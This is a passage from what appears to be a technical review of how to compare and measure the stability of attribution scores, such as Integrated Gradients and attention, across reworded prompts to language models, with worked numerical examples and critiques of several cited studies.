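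The regression's β₀ should be 1, because the ratio is 1 by definition when no parts are added, but the fitted values are 1.604 and 3.324. The parts' effects evidently do not just add up. Allowing for combinations of up to four examples raised the explained variation to about 85 percent for Mistral and 80 percent for GPT-OSS. In a further model, most of the combinations of two wrong examples that Lauziere and colleagues kept had positive effects, so a second wrong example usually did less harm than it would have done alone.

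## Making attributions from differently worded prompts comparable

Suppose "superb" has a score of 1.6 under instruction A of the film-review prompt ("Classify the sentiment of this review as positive or negative") and 1.1 under B ("Is this review positive or negative?"). The model may rely on the word less under B, but the scores could also differ because the two runs explained different answers, or because the researcher divided each score by a total that depends on the prompt's length. Before comparing wordings, a researcher has to explain the same answer under both prompts and decide which words correspond. It also helps to know how much adding meaningless text changes the scores.

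### Five choices behind every score

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution score for a language model has no fixed meaning until the researcher states five choices:

| Choice | Options for the film review |
|---|---|
| Score | The logit, log-probability or probability of "positive" |
| What stays fixed | Nothing, or the words the model has already generated |
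| Output | One token, or the whole answer |
| Generation process | One token after another, or filling in masked positions over several rounds |
| Eligible tokens | The whole input, or only the prompt |

Nguyen tested several of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. The study used Integrated Gradients (IG) from a zero baseline to attribute the logit of each generated token. When every input token could receive attribution, 29 percent of the total absolute attribution went to tokens the model had already generated, 25 percent to the question, and 10 percent to the system prompt. The remaining 36 percent went to chat-template tokens, much of it to the start marker, which acts as an attention sink.

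Generated tokens can rightly receive credit, because the model reads them when it predicts the next token. In Nguyen's example, a model translating "The dog is black" has already written "Le chien est". These words help predict "noir" because they call for an adjective. But someone who wants to know which English word "noir" translates is looking for "black". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from the credit given to generated tokens that the prompt hardly mattered.

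Some prompt wordings produce longer answers, which makes their attributions harder to compare. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that early answer tokens depend strongly on the prompt, while later ones depend increasingly on the text generated so far. If prompt A produces "Positive" and prompt B produces "The review is mostly positive", the prompt's average share of the attribution will probably be lower under B simply because the answer is longer. Comparing attributions for only the first answer token avoids this problem, because only the prompt comes before it.

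For longer answers, one way to remove generated tokens from the comparison is to drop their scores and rescale the rest. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this after scoring the whole input. In its example, a generated token had 0.14 of the credit, and dividing the other scores by 0.86 raised the prompt word "info" from 0.16 to 0.19. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the prompt words at any one step.

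Nguyen instead kept the generated tokens at their real embeddings along the whole IG path, so only the prompt embeddings moved from the baseline to the input. This changed the ranking of prompt tokens. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and the top five tokens in each ranking overlapped by 56 percent on average.

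In Integrated Gradients, a prompt word's attribution can depend on whether the generated text also moves from its baseline or stays fixed. Suppose the output is f(a, b) = ab, where a = 2 represents the generated text and b = 3 represents a prompt word. The attribution to b is 3 if both inputs move from zero to these values, but 6 if a stays at 2 and only b moves.

The same choice arises for instructions. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* dropped the instruction's scores, but its path still ran through partly erased instructions. If each instruction stays intact along the path, the scores under A and B cover the same nine words of the review, but the instruction can't receive any attribution.

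The choice of score mattered about as much. With everything else unchanged, Nguyen found these correlations between rankings of the prompt tokens:

| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

IG can rank tokens differently for probability and log-probability (last row), even though the two always rise and fall together, because it averages gradients along a path on which the probability p changes. A single gradient would give the same ranking for both, since the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, and p is the same for every token. Suppose p rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the first half of the path and from 0.01 to 0.9 in the second. The log-probability rises by about 4.6 and then by 4.5, so the two halves contribute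 almost equally to the total attribution. The probability rises by 0.01 and then by 0.89, so nearly all of its total attribution comes from the second half.

The logit differs from both because it doesn't depend on the logits of the other tokens in the vocabulary. A prompt word that raises every token's logit by the same amount raises the logit of "positive" without making that answer more likely.

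### When the model reroutes along the path

Some of the disagreement between rankings may be numerical error, because IG was very inaccurate on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In its expert layers, a router picks a few subnetworks, called experts, to process each token. As IG moves from the baseline to the prompt, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump. IG misses these jumps because it only adds up gradients along the path. For example, if a function is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, its gradient is 0 on both sides of the jump, so IG gives a total of 0 although the output rose by 1.

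Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. When the mixture-of-experts model selected its experts again at every step (rerouting), the median gap over 60 questions was 56 percent at 20 steps, 121 percent at 50 and 47 percent at 200, so adding steps did not reliably reduce it. When Nguyen kept the experts selected for the real input, the gap was 37 percent at 50 steps and 17 percent at 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models also had large, erratic gaps with rerouting.

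For comparison, Nguyen tested Steerling-8B, which fills in masked positions over several rounds. The filling order stayed fixed during attribution, and the model's gap generally shrank with more steps, from 26 percent at 128 steps to 18 percent at 256 in the base version. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the generation process.

Fixing the experts makes prompts harder to compare. If A and B send "superb" to different experts, the two sets of attributions describe different functions, and neither includes the instruction's effect on which experts are chosen. For such models, attribution rankings may be safer to compare than attribution sizes. Despite the gaps, OLMoE's rankings beat random ones for 91 percent of generated tokens in deletion tests and 78 percent in insertion tests.

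### Which answer to explain

If A leads to "positive" and B to "negative", explaining each prompt's own answer means explaining two different things. Suppose the target is the logit of the chosen answer minus that of the other one. The scores might be:

| Target | "superb", A | "thin", A | "superb", B | "thin", B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" minus "negative" for both | +1.6 | −0.9 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
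| Each prompt's own answer minus the other | +1.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 | +1.1 |

Only the sign of the target has changed in the second row, which makes both words seem to have reversed their roles. Explaining each prompt's own answer is a reasonable way to find out why one prompt failed, but not to measure how much the wording changed the scores.

One approach is to compare attributions only between prompts that lead to the same answer. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) does this and treats any change in the scores as instability in the explanation. But a model can rely on different words to reach the same answer, so a change in the scores does not necessarily mean the explanation is unstable. Restricting the comparison to prompts with the same answer also excludes those where rewording changes the answer, which are often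 the ones a researcher most wants to understand.

Another solution is to explain the same answer under both prompts. The Inseq library supports this by letting the researcher supply the answer instead of having the model generate it. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, caution that this has limits when the supplied answer is very different from what the model would write. If prompt B makes the model begin "The review is", it may be better to supply those words under both prompts and explain the next word.

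For longer answers, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens as the target. This sum depends on the answer's length, so it is comparable only if the answer is the same under both prompts.

### Why "positive" and not "negative"

Even with the same answer under both prompts, the score for "positive" mixes several influences. Some words make it likely that the answer is an adjective, others that it is a single word, and others that it is favorable. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separated such influences by asking why a model chose one token instead of another, which they call the foil. Their contrastive version of gradient × input is

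score(i) = ∇ᵢ[q(target) − q(foil)] · xᵢ,

where q is the model's output for a token, such as its logit, xᵢ is the embedding of input token i, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to that embedding.

In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the most credit to the last word, here "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. When the attribution contrasts "barking" with "crying", the credit goes to "dog", and when it contrasts "barking" with "walking", the credit goes to "stop".

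Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". The word "teenagers" determines which pronoun is correct. Overall, contrastive scores identified such words better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage was generally larger when the deciding word was farther from the answer. This is encouraging for chat prompts, where template tokens separate the review from the answer.

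Contrastive scores also remove the choice between logits and log-probabilities, which Nguyen tested. A log-probability is a logit minus a number that is the same for every candidate token, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. This equality does not hold for differences between probabilities.

With IG, researchers can attribute the difference between the target and foil outputs directly, or attribute each output separately and subtract the foil's scores from the target's, the form given in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024). Both methods give the same results if the two separate runs use the same path and steps. With gradient norms, the contrastive score is the norm of the difference between the two gradients, so the subtraction has to come before taking the norm. For example, if the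 gradients for the target and the foil are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the norm of their difference is about 4.2, but the difference between their norms is 0.

The foil is obvious when there are two labels, but less obvious in open-ended text. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) uses the token the model would have produced without the retrieved documents as the foil, and computes the probabilities of both tokens on the same input. A researcher comparing wordings could likewise use prompt A's answer as the target and prompt B's as the foil, and explain the difference between their probabilities under each prompt.

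*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) sets stricter rules for explaining models' mistakes. The target must be the model's first wrong token, and the foil must lead the model back to a correct answer when it replaces that token. The wrong token's logit must also exceed the foil's by more than one, partly because differences in numerical precision can shift logits by about 0.5. Only 17 to 41 percent of failures on four benchmarks yielded a suitable pair. The margin rule would work poorly for comparing prompt wordings, because it excludes near-ties, where answers are most likely to flip.

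Liu and colleagues' *Jacobian Scopes* offers scores that need no target token. Their method measures how far a small change to a token's embedding could move the model's final vector in a chosen direction. The direction can represent one token's logit, the largest possible change in the whole distribution of next tokens, or the model's confidence. In deletion tests, the distribution and confidence versions beat the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, though often only slightly. On one small Llama model, their best score was 1.32, compared with 1.28 for gradient × input.

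This avoids an arbitrary choice of token when many continuations are acceptable, but it does not guarantee that two prompts have the same target, because the direction comes from each prompt's own output. Under A, the largest change in the distribution might be from "positive" to "negative", and under B from "Positive" to "The". Like gradient norms, these scores have no sign.

### Matching the words

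Even with the same target, A and B give lists of different lengths, because A's instruction has ten words and B's has six, and the same nine-word review follows both. The simplest solution is to compare only the words that both prompts contain, which here are "this", "review", "positive", "or" and "negative" from the instructions, plus the whole review.

Comparing only the words that both prompts share discards the words that the edit changed, "Classify the sentiment of … as" in A and "Is" in B. If attribution shifted from "superb" to "Is" in B, the comparison would show that "superb" lost attribution but not that "Is" gained it. Matching words by spelling can also pair the wrong occurrences, because "was" appears twice in the review and "the" appears in both A's instruction and the review. Matching words by their position within each part of the prompt is safer.

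The same word can also become different tokens depending on whether a space or a line break comes before it. *ABLE* solves a similar problem between models with different tokenizers. It divides each token's score equally among its characters, then adds up the character scores within each word. This works when the text is the same but the tokens differ, but it cannot match different words across prompts, such as "Classify" in one and "Is" in another.

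The other common solution is to add up the scores in each segment, such as the instruction and the review. Dong and colleagues do this, as does the tool in Google's *Prompt Engineering with Sequence Salience*, a tutorial that shows score maps for two prompts side by side. Segment sums include every word and preserve the total, but they hide changes within a segment. Suppose that under prompt A, "superb" scores +1.6, "thin" scores −0.9 and the other words together score +0.1, while under prompt B the scores are +0.9, −0.2 and +0.1. The review's total is +0.8 both times, although both important words lost much of their effect.

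*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores in each sentence instead of adding them. The total describes the influence of a whole instruction, while the average describes the influence of a typical word in it, so one can rise when the other falls. For example, if A's ten-word instruction has a total of 0.50 and B's six-word one has 0.42, the total falls from A to B, but the average rises from 0.05 to 0.07.

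A third option is to avoid matching words between prompts. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compared model internals on rewritten political statements of different lengths, intervening only at the last position of the prompt, which every version has. This method needs no assumptions about which words correspond, but it cannot show which words were responsible.

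### Raw and rescaled scores

Raw IG scores depend on the baseline, and prompts of different lengths have different baselines. If the baseline is a row of zero embeddings, a 19-token prompt needs four more of them than a 15-token prompt. Reports should therefore give the model's output on each baseline beside the scores. Otherwise, readers could mistake the effect of a different baseline for an effect of the wording.

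Researchers often rescale attribution scores to make prompts easier to compare, and the result depends on what they divide by. Dividing by the signed total is risky when some words have positive scores and others negative, because the total can be close to zero or negative. If "superb" has a score of 1.6 under both prompts but the totals are 0.2 and −0.1, the rescaled scores are 8 and −16. Tan and colleagues leave out special tokens, such as the start marker, and then divide by the largest remaining absolute score. This prevents the attention sink from setting the scale, but the word with the largest absolute score then always has a rescaled score of 1 or −1.

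Nguyen calculated the percentages by dividing by the sum of the absolute scores, which favors long segments. Ten instruction words with scores that alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 have no net effect, but their absolute scores add up to 1.0, compared with 0.6 for six such words. A longer instruction can therefore get a larger percentage from noise alone. Reporting each segment's signed sum as well would reveal this.

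### Dilution by added text

Attention weights are already rescaled, because each head's weights add up to one. Suppose a head attends equally to ten tokens, two of which are keywords. The keywords receive 2/10, or 0.20, of its attention. If five more tokens are added in front and the head attends equally to all fifteen, the keywords' share falls by a third, to 2/15, or 0.133, even though the original tokens' attention scores going into the softmax haven't changed.

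*LaPA²* (2025) calls this attention dilution. It shows that when all positions have the same expected score, a segment's expected share is its length divided by the length of the whole text. In practice, the share also depends on the added tokens' scores. In the example, suppose every original token contributes 1 to the softmax total. Five added tokens lower the keywords' share only to 2/10.5, or 0.19, if they contribute 0.1 each, but to 2/25, or 0.08, if they contribute 3 each.

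Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked for the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96 percent of questions correctly. When similar statements about codes filled the same positions, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same word.

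Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the correct statement in the eight heads that attended to it most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this share could fall to about 0.35, roughly half its level in a short prompt, before accuracy dropped. A drop in attention share between two wordings may therefore have no effect on the answer. Liu did not change the attention directly, so the link between attention and accuracy is a correlation.

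Leaving out the added tokens and rescaling the remaining attention weights to sum to 1 undoes simple dilution, because the ratio of two weights depends only on their own scores. In the example, the original ten tokens hold 10/15 of the attention, and 0.133 divided by 0.667 is 0.20 again. The correction is exact only within one head, so it has to come before averaging over heads. In a real model, the added text can also change the later tokens' vectors from the second layer on, which changes the scores themselves, and rescaling cannot remove that effect.

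Adding a token to a prompt does not automatically lower the other tokens' IG scores. If the target does not depend on the added token, that token gets a score of zero and the other scores stay the same. But if the added token draws attention away from "superb", it can reduce that word's real effect on the target, and the word's IG score will reflect the reduction.

Repeating content causes a different problem. Suppose either of two copies of an instruction is enough for the model, as in the function min(a + b, 1) with a = b = 1. IG with a zero baseline gives each copy 0.5, whereas a single copy would get 1. Deleting either copy changes nothing, so a deletion test gives each copy 0. Treating the copies as one segment, by adding their IG scores or deleting them together, restores the score of 1 with both methods.

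Sengupta and colleagues propose scoring each part of a prompt by the information it adds beyond all the other parts. They claim to prove that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the existing parts unchanged, but this is false for exact copies. Copying an instruction lowers the original's score to zero under their formula, because the original no longer adds any information beyond the other parts.

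### Position

Adding text also moves everything after it. *FocuSFT* (2026) notes that tokens at the beginning and end of a prompt get more attention regardless of their relevance. In Google's tutorial, the writers took a prompt for recommending dishes and moved two rules about the answer from before the worked examples to after them. The rules' wording stayed the same, but the influence spread more widely over the examples.

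*RoutePrism* (2026), which tests how AI agents use stored memories, controls for both length and position. One control adds neutral text until the two prompts have the same total length. Another adds it before and after the part that varies, so that the question also starts at the same position in both prompts. For the film review, this would mean padding B until the review starts at the same token position as in A.

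The model must be able to attend to the padding. Some researchers keep the padding's position numbers but block all attention to it, hoping to isolate the effect of length. In Liu's test, this lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while the same padding did not lower accuracy when the model could attend to it. The likely reason is that blocking the padding leaves a long gap between positions, which did not occur in the model's training.

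Visible padding can also reduce accuracy. About 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 59.1 to 36.0 percent, while neutral text lowered it to 57.5 percent. Researchers should check that padding doesn't change the model's answers before using it as a control.

### Prompts that change everything except the meaning

Variant C puts "You are a film critic" in front of A. Even with well-matched padding, testing whether this prefix works because of its meaning requires a control prefix of the same length and form but without the relevant content. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), putting a list of French and English word pairs before English test questions raised the score of a small model trained on French by 2.33 points. A list of unrelated statements raised it by 2.60 points, and a list of tautologies by 1.60, so the gain from the word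 pairs does not show that the model was using the translations.

*Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2026) uses this kind of control to study prefixes. It presents each question with no prefix, with a tag naming its subject, with one naming the wrong subject, with one containing a meaningless string, and with a sentence such as "You are a Math Expert." The meaningless tag is a good control for the other tags but a weaker one for the sentence, which differs in form and possibly in length.

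Suitable controls for "You are a film critic" might be "Today is a rainy day", which adds text without a role, and "You are a tax lawyer", which adds an irrelevant role. Each has five words, but the researcher would also need to check that the token counts match. Suppose the attention share of "superb" is 0.20 under prompt A, 0.15 with the rainy day sentence added and 0.12 with the film critic sentence added. The film critic sentence lowers the share by 0.08, but unrelated text lowers it by 0.05, which leaves 0.03 for the role. The tax lawyer sentence would show whether an irrelevant role has the same effect.

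Scores from different prompts should be compared within each review, because reviews differ greatly. Suppose three reviews have scores of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 with the control prefix and 0.26, 0.45 and 0.67 with the role. The two sets of scores overlap almost completely, but the changes within each review are −0.04, −0.05 and −0.03. These changes have a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.20 for the control scores, so a small effect of wording becomes visible.

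Each meaning also needs to be tested with several wordings. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave a small Llama model five wordings of an instruction to count repeated tokens. One produced the answer 14, two produced 8, and two produced the correct answer, 10. The internal results also differed, though just before a late layer the model's internal state pointed to 10 under both the wording that led to 14 and one that led to 10. Comparing only two wordings could have led to quite different conclusions depending on the pair, so the paper reports each wording separately. In the film critic example, this means writing several versions of the role and of the control, and checking whether the difference between the groups exceeds the spread within them.

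Huang and colleagues measured how much models' agreement with political statements varied, on a scale from one to seven. For Gemma-3-4B, typical differences were 0.24 to 0.42 points between repeated answers to one prompt, 0.63 to 1.23 between wordings of one statement, and 2.10 to 2.31 between statements. Researchers could divide the variation in attribution scores in the same way. With a fixed target, scores would barely vary between repeats, because computing IG and attention weights involves no random sampling.

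Comparing attributions across wordings assumes that the wordings mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues had a language model write the rewordings and then checked each by hand. Of 239 statements, 238 could take the form "What organizers should be able to request is …", but only 122 had a valid version that replaced the verb with a phrase like "make a request". The results for the two kinds of rewording therefore come from partly different sets of statements, and a fair comparison would use only the statements that have both versions.

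Even rewrites checked by hand may not keep the original meaning. One of their meaning-preserving rewrites begins "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request". English readers may take this to mean the certificate and nothing else, which the original does not imply. If a model's scores change under that wording, the cause may be a real difference in meaning.

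## Measuring how stable attributions are when a prompt is reworded

Two prompts rarely give exactly the same attributions, even with the same target score and matching words. Attribution stability is how little the attribution scores change across variants of a prompt. Researchers usually express it as a single number, but the same pair of prompts can look stable on one common measure and unstable on another.

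### Four measures of similarity

Suppose a researcher scores five words of the film review under instructions A ("Classify the sentiment of this review as positive or negative") and B ("Is this review positive or negative?"). The researcher takes the absolute values and rescales them to add up to one:

| Word | Share under A | Rank under A | Share under B | Rank under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
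| "thin" | 0.25 | 2 | 0.32 | 1 |
| "acting" | 0.15 | 3 | 0.10 | 5 |
| "but" | 0.12 | 4 | 0.16 | 3 |
| "plot" | 0.08 | 5 | 0.12 | 4 |

Spearman correlation compares the rankings and ignores the size of the shares. Without ties, it is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. The squared differences here are 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

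Top-k overlap considers only the k highest-ranked words. The usual version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words in both top-k lists by the number in at least one of them. "Superb" and "thin" are the top two words under both instructions, so the top-2 overlap is 1. The top-3 lists share two of four distinct words, which gives 0.5. Some papers divide by k instead, which would give 0.67, so overlaps from different papers are not always comparable.

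Cosine similarity treats the two lists as vectors a and b and measures the angle between them:

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, and here it is 0.96. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|. Here it is 0.15, so 15 percent of the attribution moved from "superb" and "acting" to the other three words. A lower distance means greater stability.

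A researcher could therefore describe this pair as perfectly stable (top-2 overlap), nearly unchanged (cosine similarity) or only moderately similar (Spearman correlation). The top-1 overlap is 0, because the most important word changed. In other cases the measures disagree even more:

| Comparison | Spearman | Top-2 overlap | Top-3 overlap | Cosine | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
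| A and B, plus a start marker with a share of 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| A and the same shares in reverse order | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Nearly equal shares and their reverse | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The second row adds an attention sink that takes the same large share under both instructions and shrinks the other words' shares in proportion. Most of the measures now suggest greater stability, although those words' relative shares are the same as before. In the last row, the shares run from 0.202 down to 0.198, so reversing their order hardly changes any attribution but produces the worst possible rank correlation.

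All four measures also would not detect a reversal of sign, such as "thin" going from −0.25 to +0.25, because the shares are absolute values. If A's other shares are taken as positive scores, the cosine similarity between the signed scores before and after this reversal would be 0.53. Integrated Gradients (IG) scores have meaningful signs, so it makes sense to compute their cosine similarity before taking absolute values.

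### What to compare a stability figure with

A Spearman correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence of stability when only five words are ranked, because a random ranking would agree with A's at least that well 17.5 percent of the time (21 of the 120 possible orderings). With 50 words, a correlation of 0.6 would almost never arise by chance. A cosine similarity well above zero may also mean very little, because shares can't be negative. Even the exact reverse of A's ranking scores 0.55.

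The researcher also needs to know how similar the scores are when nothing relevant has changed. Running the same prompt again gives this upper reference level, which matters most for methods that delete words at random or sample the model's answers. IG involves no sampling, so changing the number of integration steps is a better check. The researcher can also retrain or fine-tune the model with a different random seed to see how much the attributions depend on randomness in training.

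An unrelated instruction gives a lower reference level. For example, the researcher could keep the review but ask which language it is in. If the scores for the review's words still look much the same, the similarity probably comes from features such as word position, punctuation or general word frequency, and not from the task. One way to combine the two reference levels is

(s(reworded) − s(unrelated)) / (s(repeated) − s(unrelated)),

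where s is the average similarity to the original prompt's scores. Suppose that s is 0.95 for repeated runs and 0.80 for rewordings. If unrelated instructions score 0.10, the result is 0.82, and rewording preserves most of what is specific to the task. If unrelated instructions score 0.75, the result is only 0.25, even though the similarity between rewordings is still 0.80.

### Pairs with the same answer

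An output-preserving pair is two prompt variants to which the model gives the same answer. Researchers score these pairs separately because some change in attribution is unavoidable when the answer changes. Suppose the logit for "positive" is 1.2 higher than the logit for "negative" under prompt A and 0.3 lower under prompt B, and the two logits are equal at the baseline. By completeness, the IG scores for this difference add up to 1.2 under A and −0.3 under B, so they can't all be the same. Mixing such pairs with output-preserving ones would make IG look unstable when its scores correctly reflect a change in the output.

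Two prompts can still produce the same answer with different target scores. If "positive" leads by 3.0 logits under A and 0.4 under B, the answer is the same, but completeness again requires different attributions. It therefore helps to report the change in target score alongside the change in attribution, or to compare only pairs whose target scores are close. Measuring only pairs with the same answer also favors easy examples, where a model can change substantially internally without changing its answer.

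### RISE and the argument against stability

Sengupta and colleagues, whose comparisons include only output-preserving pairs, argue that high stability can be a bad sign. A method may spread credit over everything that looks relevant, including repeated instructions, and give similar scores for every wording without identifying what the model needed. Their own method, which scores each part of a prompt by the information it adds beyond the others, is called RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation). The score of part Cᵢ is

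RISE(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ; T | the other parts) / (the sum of this quantity over all parts),

where T is the model's next token and I is conditional mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about T from learning Cᵢ when the other parts are already known.

The evaluation of RISE used GPT-2 and 20 items from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Parts of each prompt were duplicated, paraphrased or reordered without changing the answer. The evaluation's "duplicate splitting" score measures how much attribution is split across repeated content, and lower is better.

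| Method | Spearman | Top-5 overlap | Duplicate splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Perturbation (removing parts) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

RISE had by far the least stable ranking. Sengupta and colleagues consider this desirable because RISE is designed to move credit from repeated text to parts that add something new. But one could defend any unstable method this way, so the claim needs separate evidence that the credit moved to the right place. The duplicate-splitting results do not provide it. Sengupta and colleagues print RISE's 0.50 in bold and write that RISE suppresses redundancy better than the alternatives, but attention's 0.29 is clearly lower.

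For RISE, the paper's main table gives a rank correlation of 0.31 and duplicate splitting of 0.50. Its appendix gives rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.74 and duplicate splitting of 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the type of rewording. Averaging the appendix figures over the three types could not produce those in the main table. The appendix covers "all validation examples", which may be a larger set, but the gap is too large to trust either set of figures without an explanation.

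RISE gives exact copies a score of zero, which also conflicts with the example Sengupta and colleagues use to motivate it. In the example, a visitor asks for directions, hears the same correct advice from two people, and turns left. Sengupta and colleagues argue that the first person should get the credit for the turn and the second almost none, but their formula gives neither any credit. Likewise, both copies of a necessary instruction score zero, even though deleting both could ruin the answer. A version in the appendix scores several parts as a group, which would avoid the problem if the researcher grouped the copies first.

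The general argument still holds, because a method can be stable for reasons unrelated to how the model uses the prompt. Sengupta and colleagues give an example with five parts in which perturbation assigned 0.92 of the credit to the question, since removing the question disrupts almost any answer. A method that always ranked the question first and the other four parts at random would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.5 between wordings. Its top-5 overlap would be 1, since there are only five parts.

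Diffuse credit explains attention's correlation of 0.68 less convincingly. Spreading credit evenly keeps cosine similarity high and total variation low, but it makes rankings unstable, because tiny changes can reorder nearly equal shares. A fixed bias toward certain positions or longer parts would better explain a stable ranking.

A further test on 30 GPT-2 prompts with overlapping passages gives some evidence that stable attention scores can be unfaithful. Removing the two parts ranked highest by attention reduced the likelihood of the answer less, on average, than removing the two ranked lowest, though the results varied widely. Perturbation, which removes one part at a time, and RISE both ranked the parts in a more useful order. Their averages and spreads were identical to the last printed digit, so this test gives no reason to prefer RISE to the simpler perturbation method.

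### Small edits and paraphrased conversations

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, measured attribution stability in models they could access only through inputs and outputs. Their method, gSMILE, removes or replaces words in a prompt, measures how much the answer's meaning changes, and fits a linear regression to estimate each word's influence. To test stability, they added a trivial token to the end of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1.

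If both sets contain the same number of words, a Jaccard overlap of 0.44 means that about 61 percent of the important words stayed the same, and an overlap of 0.62 means that about 77 percent did. This is still a lot of change for one added token.

Some of the change may be noise. When Dehghani and colleagues scored the unchanged prompt "What is the meaning of life?" ten times, the standard deviation of a word's score was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for Llama 3.1. The two models with the lower overlaps also had scores that varied more without any edit. These figures come from one prompt and use a different measure, so they can't be subtracted from the overlaps. The Jaccard overlap between repeated runs would have given a direct baseline. The overlaps also may not apply to current models, since these three are old.

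In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (September 2026), Subramanian, Islam and Khan trained a separate model, MTAG-Probe, to identify which user messages had pushed a chatbot toward an unsafe answer. They then replaced each user message with a full paraphrase and left the chatbot's replies unchanged. The average Spearman correlation between the original messages' scores and the paraphrases' scores was 0.419.

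At least some of the instability behind this low correlation made the attributions worse, rather than just reshuffling unimportant messages. Measured against the study's labels for which messages mattered, MTAG-Probe's F1 score fell from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100. It was still good at finding the relevant words within a message, where its F1 score fell only from 91.4 to 88.0.

The researchers made the labels by replacing messages or phrases in the original conversations with neutral text and regenerating the replies. Paraphrasing could change which messages matter, and a correct change in attribution would then look like a mistake when compared with the original labels. Keeping the chatbot's replies fixed also doesn't mean it would have given the same replies to the paraphrased messages.

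MTAG-Probe's scores are not attention weights or gradients, so the correlation of 0.419 does not measure the stability of either. Subramanian and colleagues computed IG only for the original wording, where it ranked a relevant message first in 49.5 percent of conversations, compared with 71.6 percent for gradient × input. They did not measure how IG scores change under paraphrase, and neither did the RISE and gSMILE papers, so none of their stability figures show how stable IG is.

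### Interactions between words

Scores for single words can hide changes in how words work together. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, therefore divided the model's output among groups of words. Their output v is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. They masked every possible combination of words in a question and its answer options. In its basic form, the interaction effect of a group S is

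I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) × v(S′),

where the sum covers every subset S′ of the group, including the empty one, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S′) is the output when only the words in S′ remain.

Suppose that for the phrase "not bad", the log-odds of "positive" are 0 with both words masked, −0.2 with only "not" visible, −1.5 with only "bad" visible, and 0.8 with both visible. The interaction effect of the pair is 0.8 − (−0.2) − (−1.5) + 0 = 2.5. Adding the words' individual effects, −0.2 and −1.5, to this interaction effect gives the full output of 0.8.

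To compare two prompts, Qin and colleagues take every group with a substantial effect under at least one of them and compute

|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2),

where I and I′ are the group's rescaled effects under the two prompts. The average over groups, questions and pairs of prompts is the model's interaction-based prompt sensitivity. It runs from 0 for identical effects to 2, the value for any effect that changes sign. In one of their examples, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the effect of "lay" and "eggs" from 0.6242 to 0.6076, a difference of about 0.03 on this scale. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which counts as 2. A complete reversal, from 0.5175 to −0.5175, would also count as 2, so the metric makes no distinction between an effect that nearly disappears and one that turns fully around.

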